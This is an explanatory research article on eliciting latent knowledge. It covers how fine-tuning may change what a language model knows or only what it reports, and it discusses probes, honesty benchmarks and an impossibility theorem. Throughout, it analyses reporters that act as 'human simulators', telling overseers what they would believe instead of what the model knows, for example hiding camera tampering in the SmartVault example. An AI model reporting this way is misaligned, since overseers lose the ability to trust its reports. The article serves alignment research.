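# Fine-tuning that changes what a language model knows, not only what it reports

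## The predictor, the reporter and what fine-tuning changes

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows, including things its questioners cannot check. It is described as an open problem on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They describe a system in which one component holds the knowledge and another learns to answer questions about it. Language models fit this description badly because the training that teaches them to answer questions usually also adjusts the weights (the learned numbers inside the network) that store their knowledge. When an answer changes after such training, the model's knowledge may have changed, or only what it reports.

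### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond, using sensors and actuators controlled by an AI system. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage gets a high score from that model.

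A search like this can find a plan that tampers with the camera, or one that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal. The footage looks fine, and the people watching approve. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the footage correctly without inferring that the camera would stop showing the real room. Here, "knows" means roughly that the predictor's internal state carries the information, whether or not the predicted video reveals it.

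Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask the system directly whether the diamond is still there. They imagine the predictor working in two stages, first figuring out what is happening and then turning the result into video. The reporter is a second "head", an extra output attached to the first stage that uses its computation to answer questions. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they train the reporter on easy cases, such as a vault run by a weak AI whose tampering is obvious. The researchers hope it will still answer honestly in hard cases.

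Two different reporters would pass that training. A direct translator takes the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, the direct translator finds the points that hold the diamond and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator ignores most of that internal state. It predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Wherever the person would be right, both reporters give the same answer and earn the same training score. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool the person, which is the case the reporter was meant to handle. Where the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

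The 2021 report states the problem more precisely in an appendix. Language models differ from the setup sketched here because they have no separate video stage and usually no separate reporter head. The same network predicts text and answers questions. It is a fixed predictor if its weights are frozen while a reporter is trained on top of it, and a moving predictor if training the reporter changes those weights, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

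### Which weights each kind of training moves

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts all of them by training the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. A language model learns most of what it knows about the world at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the process on prompts paired with the answers the developers want. In its full form, it can change any weight and changes most of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared published models before and after this stage and found only 6–15% of the weights unchanged.

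In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model writes its own answers, people or an automatic scorer rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This can also change every weight, but in the same comparison 68.5–96% of them were unchanged afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training only the weights that had changed reproduced the fully trained model, with over 99.9% of weights matching to within $10^{-4}$.

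Rounding hides some of the changes that reinforcement learning makes to the predictor. Developers commonly run models in a 16-bit number format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a more precise copy of the weights, kept during training, accumulates these small changes until some become large enough to show in the 16-bit version. In a 30-billion-parameter model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights changed at any one update, while the underlying 32-bit update had no such sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) disputes part of this, arguing that rounding exaggerates a real bias in where the updates fall but does not create it. In any case, the share of weights that changed is a poor guide to how much knowledge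 changed, since nobody has shown that changing a model's answer about a fact requires changing many weights.

Low-rank adapters are a cheaper way to do either kind of fine-tuning. The method comes from *LoRA* (2021), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and trains two thin matrices beside it: $B$, of size $d \times r$, and $A$, of size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The layer then computes with

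$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. As *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, the product $BA$ is added to the pretrained weights when the model is deployed.

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review of the method, credits the frozen weights $W_0$ with maintaining the model's foundational knowledge. This holds for $W_0$ alone, since removing the adapter restores the original model, just as reloading a saved copy would. But the fine-tuned model answers questions using the sum of $W_0$ and the adapter's update. For eliciting knowledge, it is therefore a predictor that changes during training, however few parameters are trained.

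### From Canberra to Sydney

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. After fine-tuning it answers "Sydney".

The model may have lost the fact. In that case, nothing in the network singles out Canberra as the capital any more, and if Sydney has fully replaced it, the model will also put the national parliament in Sydney. No reporter can undo this change in knowledge, because even a perfect direct translator would report the new error.

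The model may instead still store the fact but have lost the ability to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that models often store facts they fail to recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model also answered ordinary questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions (from the band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band). The strongest models stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When models built for step-by-step reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled. The study tested only finished models, so it doesn't show how much of this failure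 fine-tuning caused. When fine-tuning does make a model lose access to a fact it still stores, the loss is called spurious forgetting.

The model may instead have learned to say something else. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to do this, mostly with low-rank adapters. The models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could usually read the right answer even when the prompt contained Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts.

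That is encouraging, but the design helped, because the same fine-tuning rewarded correct answers under Alice's name and so kept the truth in use throughout. Training a model to say "Sydney" to everybody would never reward the correct answer. The experiments also don't settle the question for capitals, because the truthful and untruthful baselines on the capitals dataset were so close that the scores were mostly noise.

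Lost access and a learned substitute are both reporting changes, because the knowledge stays intact while the route from knowledge to answer changes. Real transcripts are not always so easy to classify. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes one in which a model working out the capital of Greece recalls Athens, starts to doubt it, and finally answers Thessaloniki. The model evidently had the fact available but did not answer with it. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a small reasoning model trying to locate the Sydney Opera House mentions in passing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Nobody can tell whether fine-tuning contributed to that error without testing the model it was fine-tuned from.

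### Measuring what a model knows

The easiest way to measure what a model knows is to ask a question once and mark the reply right or wrong. But the result also depends on the question's wording and the method of choosing tokens, and a model can know a good deal and still give a wrong or evasive reply. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that the correct answer often ranked among a model's most likely tokens even when the model's output was "unsure".

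A correct answer can also mislead. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) prints a small model's replies before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and stops. Afterwards, it gives the same answer but falsely adds that Canberra is the country's largest city, with over 3 million people, on the northern coast. Canberra is inland in the south-east and has around half a million people. Both replies would pass a check for the word "Canberra". The comparison does not prove that the training damaged anything, because the earlier model might have made the same errors if its reply had been longer.

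A model's answer also depends on the situation in which it is asked. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that MASK, a test of honesty, first elicits what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that highly capable models tended to get over 70% of the belief questions right, yet no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The test separates honesty from accuracy, provided that the unpressured answer is what the model believes. MASK would count a model fine-tuned to say "Sydney" in every setting as believing that answer.

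Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and looking at the spread of answers. It catches facts that surface only occasionally, but it also counts some lucky guesses as knowledge and misses a surprising number of facts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. They then manually added the correct answer to the list and ranked the candidates with a probe trained on other facts. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. One model gave a probability of 0.76 to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries, but the probe ranked it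 first.

Implied questions test whether a model can use a fact to answer more than the direct question about it. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of knowledge leaves this out, although a model that knows Paris is the capital of France should presumably also know that Paris is in France. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested this with a game. They trained eight models on false statements, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. They then used a fixed rule to guess which of eight city cards showed the true capital, based only on the model's answers to seven questions of the form "is the capital one of these four cities?"

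When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, their choices matched the false capital on only 2.7–21.3% of boards, which was 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements. The direct answers alone would have suggested that these models had lost the fact. The weakness of implied questions is that answering them takes skill as well as knowledge. The smallest model found the right card only 56.5% of the time even after truthful training, so a failure in the game may not reflect what a model knows about capitals.

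A probe is a reporter that uses the model's activations instead of its answers. Training it changes none of the model's own weights, so the predictor stays fixed. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the network may never use it when computing an answer. Low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to find it. Using a more powerful probe is risky because, according to a criticism reported in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use. Probes also raise a smaller version of the SmartVault worry, since a probe trained on human labels might learn what people would say about Australia instead of what the model has stored about it.

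The last measure is whether brief retraining recovers the fact. If it brings "Canberra" back, the fact was probably still in the weights. The inference is strongest when the retraining never mentions Australia, since otherwise the model may just have learned the fact again. If the fact doesn't come back, different retraining might still have recovered it.

Tian and Rizoiu tried both kinds of retraining, for 2,048 updates. In models that had trained on false statements alongside the true ones, further training without the affected countries increased false answers from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. In models where false statements had replaced the true ones, training on the correct facts restored the direct answers, and the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But their accuracy in the card game was 10.8%, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4% for models that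 had received the same correction but had never trained on the false statements. This result comes from three runs on a single model. Game accuracy after correction was much higher, at 82.7%, in models that had trained on the true and false statements together.

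## What the eliciting-latent-knowledge proposal requires of the predictor

In the appendices to their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues describe two ways to train a reporter. In the first, developers train one set of weights to predict and a separate set to answer questions. In the second, they may retrain the whole network, as long as it still predicts well. The main text describes fine-tuning the predictor by adding a second head, which could mean training only the head or everything beneath it as well. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model fits only the second appendix description, which allows the whole network to change.

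### A reporter with its own weights

To make their examples concrete, the authors use a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that learns to compress what it sees into a list of numbers and to reconstruct the observation from that list. Call the footage so far $x$, the actions $a$ and the later footage $y$. The list of numbers, $z$, is the latent state, the predictor's own description of what is going on in the vault. Three models share one set of weights, $\theta$. The first guesses $z$ from $x$ and $a$. The second works out $z$ with the later footage in view as well. The third turns $z$ into footage. Training lowers the loss

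$$L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(z\mid x,a,y)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x,a)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid z)\big].$$

The first term measures how far the model's expectations were from what it concludes after seeing the outcome. The second grows when the latent state makes the actual footage look unlikely. This is the standard form, which "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says it uses, but its pseudocode draws $z$ from the earlier guess instead. That is presumably a slip, because then nothing would reward the second model for taking the later footage into account. The loss does not involve questions or answers.

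The reporter, $R$, has weights of its own, $\phi$. A person looks at a situation and poses a question, $Q$, that they think has an unambiguous answer. The predictor computes $z$ with the outcome in view, the reporter answers from $z$, and the person scores the answer, giving zero for a good one and a penalty for a bad one:

$$L_{\text{rep}}(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{human}}\big(x,a,y,Q,R_\phi(Q,z)\big)\big],\qquad z\sim q_\theta(z\mid x,a,y).$$

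The predictor's weights also appear in this second loss, because $z$ comes from the predictor. A training run that lowered $L_{\text{rep}}$ by adjusting both $\theta$ and $\phi$ would change the predictor along with the reporter. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" never specifies which weights the optimiser may change, but it describes optimising only the reporter, and the penalties it goes on to try apply to the reporter. One favours small values of $\phi$, as a proxy for simplicity. Another penalises the reporter for computing time. A third searches for a separate, simpler predictor that would fit the same reporter, and penalises the reporter according to how much better that predictor does than the real one.

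On this reading, the predictor has its knowledge before anyone trains the reporter. The reporter may or may not reveal that knowledge, but it can't change it.

The Alignment Research Center ran a contest in the two months after the report came out, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The main families of proposals in its *ELK prize results* also take the predictor as given and constrain the reporter that reads it. Some entrants penalised the reporter for relying on too many of the predictor's activations. Another penalised it for changing its answers sharply when the activations had barely changed.

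That last idea may fail if a tiny change in the predictor's state can represent a big change in the world, as when the word "not" is added to a stored sentence. A possible fix is to train the predictor itself to represent the world more smoothly, though the predictor would then no longer stay fixed. The Alignment Research Center doubted this would help, because the world is not smooth in the required way. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put the ball somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

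### A model that may change as a whole

The appendix headed "Self-contained problem statement" starts from a working model with an architecture, a loss $\mathcal{L}$, and an optimiser that finds good weights $\theta^*$. Christiano and colleagues call this the unaligned benchmark. Anyone proposing a solution may change the architecture, provided that the new model takes the same inputs, produces the same outputs, and can then answer a question in natural language. They may also change the training, provided that it uses a similar amount of computation. For example, they could optimise a modified loss, or train the original model first and then fine-tune it with a new loss. The second approach is roughly how developers turn a base model into an assistant.

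The resulting predictor must meet three conditions. It must run in about the same time as the benchmark. Its loss on the original task, when nobody asks it a question, must be about the same as the benchmark's. When asked a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer.

The "it" in the last condition is the finished model. None of the conditions directly requires that model to keep what the benchmark knew. Suppose fine-tuning has replaced Canberra with Sydney throughout the network. The model breaks none of the conditions as long as its average prediction loss hardly rises, and the rise might be very small. For example, if the fact matters to one token in ten million and losing it adds 5 units of loss each time, the average rises by 0.0000005.

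The loss condition protects knowledge that the model needs often, but not facts it rarely uses. A SmartVault predictor that lost its knowledge of how people tamper with cameras would mispredict the footage after every such attempt, which would noticeably raise the loss if the training data contained many attempts.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) is mostly about video prediction, but it notes that its problem statement applies almost word for word to agents trained by reinforcement learning, and to any system that gained knowledge through gradient descent because the knowledge lowered its loss. Language models are such systems, whether or not they have a separate latent state $z$.

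### When a model counts as knowing

The success conditions depend on what the model "knows", but Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect to have one before somebody solves the problem. They test proposals by looking for counterexamples. One researcher proposes a training method, another describes a case in which the resulting model gives answer $A$ although it knew that $A'$ was better, and people judge whether it really knew. They list informal signs of knowledge to help with that judgement. They don't claim that knowledge requires every sign, but they consider a case that clearly shows them all to be compelling evidence against the method.

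Some of the signs concern the question, which must be clearly about something in the world, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and must have been just as clear in the training examples. The two answers must differ a lot. The diamond's location must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must also understand how people talk about diamonds well enough to answer correctly wherever people can check, so that a misunderstanding can't explain a wrong answer.

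The remaining conditions concern the model's computation. The diamond's location must affect the prediction loss. Some feature inside the model must reliably track that location, and this tracking must be part of why the loss is low. The tracking must also have made a difference on the input in question. The model's prediction must score much better in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than it would have if the diamond were still there, and the same feature must be the reason.

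This standard is stricter than a successful probe, because the feature has to improve the network's predictions. It also distinguishes the two explanations of "Sydney". A fine-tuned model that always answers "Sydney" may still use the fact that Canberra is the capital when it predicts the next word of a news story about the Australian parliament. By these signs, the model still knows the right answer, and saying "Sydney" is a failure of elicitation. If the model no longer has that feature, most of the computational signs of knowledge are also missing, and the same answer no longer counts as a failure of elicitation.

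The standard does not cover some questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI that attributes flu to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. The paper would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a decisive counterexample, because the overseers' idea is too poor to determine the right answer.

### Sharing weights with the reporter

A reporter that learns together with the predictor can become a human simulator by reusing the predictor's model of how people behave instead of building its own. The predictor needs a good model of this kind to predict footage with people in it. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is "almost inevitable" under joint training. Reuse is presumably even easier in language models, since pretraining consists largely of predicting what people write.

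*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves the reporter's reuse of the predictor's weights out of its main counterexamples. It argues that blocking this reuse would not solve the problem, because a reporter could learn to simulate people from scratch, and that might still be simpler than translating the predictor's state honestly. It also expresses doubt that anyone could exploit the shared weights to favour the direct translator, because the human simulator would benefit from them too.

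"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" returns to weight sharing when it discusses labelling errors. Such errors favour the human simulator, so it helps to need few labels. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The paper rejects one obvious way to learn from fewer examples, which is to let the reporter share parameters with the predictor, because sharing may itself tilt training towards imitating people. It accepts that the reporter may need a lot of data as a result. Fine-tuning a language model to answer questions does share parameters in this way, and it works with comparatively few examples because the weights that learn to answer have already learned to predict.

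The proposal's practical advice is to train many different reporting heads and treat an action as suspect if any head reports tampering. This also fits a single predictor better. If all the heads read the same fixed predictor, any disagreement between them must come from the reporting. If each head had its own fine-tuned copy of the predictor, the copies might know different things.

### An earlier design that moves the predictor on purpose

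Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a design in which answering questions is meant to shape what the network learns about the world. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post by a researcher who worked with him on the idea, restates the design in pseudocode and looks for ways it could fail.

One network contains a world model, from which it deduces statements, and two heads that answer questions. The honest head translates the question into the network's internal language and translates the answer back. The mimicking head treats the question as a string of characters, searches the deduced statements for what a person would reply to it, and outputs that reply. If training favours simple solutions, it will tend to favour mimicry, because the mimicking head doesn't need a way to translate between the internal language and English.

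Christiano's remedy splits the weights into $\theta_1$, which holds both heads and much of the world model, and $\theta_2$, which holds the rest, including the model of people. The scheme chooses $\theta_1$ first and then $\theta_2$, on condition that the heads agree on the training questions. The mimicking head says what the modelled people would say, so the heads agree only if those people use language as the honest head does. Much of $\theta_2$ therefore follows from $\theta_1$ and needs no separate specification.

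Christiano illustrated the saving with invented figures. Suppose the world model takes $N$ bits to specify, the honest head 10,000 and the mimicking head 1,000. Half the world model and both heads cost $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. If agreement saves 10,000 bits on the other half, the total is

$$(N/2 + 11{,}000) + (N/2 - 10{,}000) = N + 1{,}000,$$

which is what the world model and the mimicking head would cost without the honest one. So the scheme gets a tie at best, and it needs a further step to make training prefer honesty.

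This is the reverse of freezing the predictor. Christiano noted that training might bring the heads into agreement by making the modelled world so simple that every question had a simple answer. He suggested treating the honest head as fixed when computing the training signal for agreement, but said he was uneasy about how well he understood the result.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes related failures of a modified version, in which the heads must agree on all possible inputs except those a person couldn't be expected to understand. The network can adopt a model of people in which some complicated event never happens. For example, if nobody in the modelled world ever chooses to live for a million years, the network need not work out how such a person would answer questions. Or it can adopt a model of people with "rocks for brains", who understand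 nothing, so that the exception covers every question. Such a model can't fit the training data, but it meets the agreement condition so simply that the condition no longer saves enough bits to offset those the honest head requires. The post treats this as basically fatal to the modified version.

The December report includes a generalised form of the design among the approaches that Christiano and colleagues found most promising. In this form, the consistency condition fills in part of the reporter, whereas in the earlier design it filled in part of the world model.

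### An impossibility theorem for feedback on behaviour

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem by representing the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. In the paper's first example, a weather reporter reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so the reward can't depend on it directly.

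An agent, written $\Gamma$, is a rule that picks a policy for every possible shift in the environment, such as a move to a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge. It is robustly capable if it picks an optimal policy under every shift. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of turning a given agent $\Gamma_0$ into a new agent $\Gamma_1$ that can answer questions about the environment, is robustly capable at the original task, and is honest. Developers do this with a training strategy, which consists of a reward that depends only on what they observe, a procedure for collecting data from situations they can access, and an algorithm that takes $\Gamma_0$ and the data and returns $\Gamma_1$.

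An honest answer is the agent's own best guess. If $\mathcal{M}^A$ is the agent's model of the environment and $o$ is what it observes, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y.$$

The model here is the answering agent's, so after training it is $\Gamma_1$'s, as in the 2021 problem statement. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate report and rules a good goal offside. He is honest because he says what he believes, and a fine-tuned model that has come to believe in Sydney is honest by the same definition.

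The capability requirement might exclude such a model. Richens and Everitt proved in earlier work that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that performs close to optimally under every shift must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. An agent that had lost a fact its task depended on would therefore not perform close to optimally under at least one shift. Requiring this protects knowledge far better than requiring a similar average loss, but no existing language model performs optimally under every shift.

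When agents this capable have enough information to determine the answer, their honest answers are also the true ones. Rewarding truth during training therefore rewards honesty too, and the remaining risk is how the agent behaves outside training. The main theorem concerns an evaluator who rewards the answers they believe, and who is right throughout training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. Suppose the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could return any of them. Then it may return an agent that gives the evaluator's opinion instead of its own.

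If an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training examples, an agent that learned to predict correctness would earn the same reward as one that learned to predict the engineer's label. Their predictions would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot.

The proof compares two reward functions. $U$ gives a reward of 1 for the answer most likely to be true given what the agent observes, and $\tilde U$ gives a reward of 1 for matching the evaluator. The two rewards are always equal in training, so the same policies are optimal for both. An agent that has a correct model of the world and pursues $\tilde U$ everywhere is the human simulator. Its training behaviour is also optimal for $U$, so an indifferent strategy may return it. In some situation outside training, the truth is $y^*$ but the evaluator believes $y_E$, and the agent answers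 $y_E$.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If an agent can learn to predict those mistakes, it has to copy them to be robustly capable.

The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference, under which a strategy may return any agent with a perfect training record, since the human simulator has such a record. Friedl and colleagues don't estimate how likely the bad outcome is. Their theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, or methods that developers know to favour honest agents. The 2021 report's penalties on complexity and computing time were attempts to find a method of the second kind.

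In other respects their setting is easier than the 2021 setting. The agent and the developers share the same variables, so nobody has to translate between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The agent never misreads its observations, questions concern only the values of variables, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. Unlike the main theorem, the companion theorem also needs the special conditions behind Richens and Everitt's result.

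Freezing the predictor is not enough to avoid the main theorem's conclusion. The dishonest agent in the proof has a correct model of the world and differs from the honest one only in which reward it pursues. If developers freeze a predictor with that model and train only a reporter, the honest and dishonest solutions still fit the same data, provided the reporter is large enough to work out both the truth and the evaluator's opinion.

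The theorem also does not show whether training changes what the agent knows. The formalism has no separate predictor whose weights could change or stay fixed, and the proof never refers to what $\Gamma_0$ believed. An agent that had come to share the evaluator's mistaken beliefs would give the same wrong answers as the human simulator, yet it would count as honest under Friedl and colleagues' definition.

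## How a changing predictor weakens guarantees about the reporter

Freezing the predictor guarantees that, for every input, its internal state and prediction are the same after the reporter's training as before. If that state contained the right answer and the reply is wrong, the reporter caused the error.

Developers give this up when they let the reporter's training change the predictor, as the 2021 problem statement allows. Christiano and colleagues give several reasons to expect trouble when they discuss wrong labels, prediction loss and the parts of the predictor that each kind of reporter needs. The conclusions about a changing predictor are inferences from their premises, and the small calculations that illustrate them are not in the 2021 report.

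### Wrong labels can become wrong beliefs

If the predictor is fixed and a person labels an answer wrongly, only the reporter can change to fit the label, which favours the human simulator. A comment in the discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that even correct labels may reward a model of people, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and choosing the wording a person would use takes a fairly good understanding of how people think.

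If the predictor can move, training can also fit the wrong label by changing the belief behind the answer. This step goes beyond what Christiano and colleagues argue, but a network with three weights is enough to show it:

$$z = wx,\qquad p = az,\qquad q = rz.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ the latent state, $p$ a prediction and $q$ the answer to a question. Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a good fake. The prediction is about what a jeweller will find next week, and the question is whether the diamond is gone now. For both, 1 means "gone" and 0 means "still there". With $x = w = a = r = 1$, both outputs are 1 and both are right. The labeller, fooled by the fake, labels the answer 0.

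Take half the squared error as the loss, so that $L = \tfrac12 q^2$, and a step size of 0.1. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = qz = 1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = qrx = 1.$$

With $w$ frozen, one step lowers $r$ to 0.9, so the answer falls to 0.9 and the prediction stays at 1. With $w$ free, the same step lowers both $w$ and $r$ to 0.9, so the answer falls to 0.81 and the prediction to 0.9. The network's prediction of what the jeweller would find has moved towards the labeller's mistake, although nobody trained the network on what the jeweller would find.

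More steps widen the gap. The weights $w$ and $r$ start equal and receive equal gradients, so they decrease together, which also lowers the prediction.

| Training | $w$ | $a$ | $r$ | Prediction $p$ | Answer $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $w$ frozen, 1 step | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $w$ free, 1 step | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| $w$ frozen, 100 steps | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
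| $w$ free, 100 steps | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| $w$ free, with $p$ trained too, until it settles | 0.78 | 1.28 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row adds the prediction to the training. If the network also learns from the jeweller's actual finding on the same input, the loss becomes

$$L = \tfrac12(p-1)^2 + \tfrac12 q^2.$$

This loss is zero when $w = a = 1$ and $r = 0$, which gives $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. So the network can fit a wrong label and still make the right prediction. Gradient descent finds such a solution here, although the prediction drops to about 0.79 over the first six steps before it recovers.

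Training on the prediction has turned a knowledge change into a reporting change, which helps anyone who hopes to recover the knowledge later, but it hasn't made the answer right. With $r = 0$, the reporter ignores the latent state and always answers "still there". A larger network could instead learn what fools the labeller and answer as the labeller would, making it a human simulator.

How much of the error reaches the belief depends on the initial weights. The gradient on $w$ is proportional to $r^2$ here, so training a new reporter head with small weights barely changes the layers beneath it at first. With $r = 0.1$, the gradient on $w$ is 0.01 and the gradient on $r$ is 0.1. An ordinary language model has no new head, and its route from knowledge to answers already works well before fine-tuning, which corresponds to a large $r$ in the toy network. Real networks have far more parts that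 could absorb an error, so the toy network shows only that the belief can absorb it.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit label errors. Developers could penalise an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken, or find and relabel the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. The first measure would also avoid changing the predictor when the labeller is unsure, because a loss of zero produces no gradient, but it wouldn't help when the labeller is confident and wrong.

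The tolerable rate of labelling errors also depends on whether the predictor can change. With a fixed predictor, a few errors may do no harm, because they matter only if they change which reporter training selects. But when training also changes the predictor, it may alter beliefs one at a time. An error rate of one in 10,000 might then leave a model honest in general but still alter the one belief in 10,000 that somebody labelled wrongly. Those beliefs would mostly concern matters that people find hard to judge, which are the ones developers most want to ask about.

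### Average loss protects rare facts poorly

The toy network kept its prediction because training continued to check it against the same input. For a whole language model, the corresponding safeguard is the condition on average prediction loss, but whether the model knows a fact that rarely comes up has little effect on that average.

Suppose one token in a million depends on a certain fact, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The average rises by

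$$10^{-6}\,(\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1) = 10^{-6}\ln 9 \approx 2.2\times 10^{-6}\ \text{nats per token}.$$

The change on the token itself is large, because the model has gone from being nearly certain of it to nearly ruling it out. If developers accepted a rise of 0.01 nats in the average, a model could lose about 4,500 facts like this one and still pass. An improvement of just 0.0022 nats on one in every thousand other tokens would completely hide the loss of this one fact.

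Testers also couldn't easily find the damage by measuring the average more carefully. If the original and fine-tuned models typically differ by half a nat on any given token for unrelated reasons, testers would need around 200 billion tokens for a change of 2.2 millionths of a nat to stand out by two standard errors. Asking about the fact would work better, but testers would already have to know which fact to ask about.

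How much it helps to mix prediction examples into the reporter's training depends on how often the relevant examples appear. If the toy network's prediction loss has one millionth the weight of its question loss, the solution with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ still exists, but the prediction falls below 0.02 before it starts to recover, and the recovery takes millions of steps. This case is harsh because the wrong label appears at every step. If the wrong label is as rare as the prediction example that contradicts it, the two losses again have comparable effects. A question set that repeatedly covers a subject the general text hardly mentions is closer to the harsh case.

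Some false beliefs barely increase prediction loss, even in situations where they matter. A predictor with the false belief that the robber always fails will predict footage of an untouched diamond, and so will a predictor that correctly represents the robber's fake screen. Their predictions differ only if the deception later becomes visible, for instance if the screen tears, as in one of the 2021 report's examples. Prediction loss can keep fine-tuning from changing a belief only to the extent that the belief affects the model's predictions, and good tampering removes most of that effect.

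### What each reporter needs from the predictor

Changing the predictor can harm an honest reporter even if the predictor loses no knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare the direct translator to a dictionary. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, the translator might check whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's model of the world are equal. The check works only while those variables keep the meanings the translator relies on, and many small changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish.

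The human simulator needs much less. As *Prizes for ELK proposals* notes (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge), it has to translate only the observations correctly. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives the idealised human answer as a formula. If $\omega$ is what the person observes, $s$ a possible course of events, and $O(s)$ what the person would observe if $s$ happened, the answer to a question $q$ is

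$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\ P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big).$$

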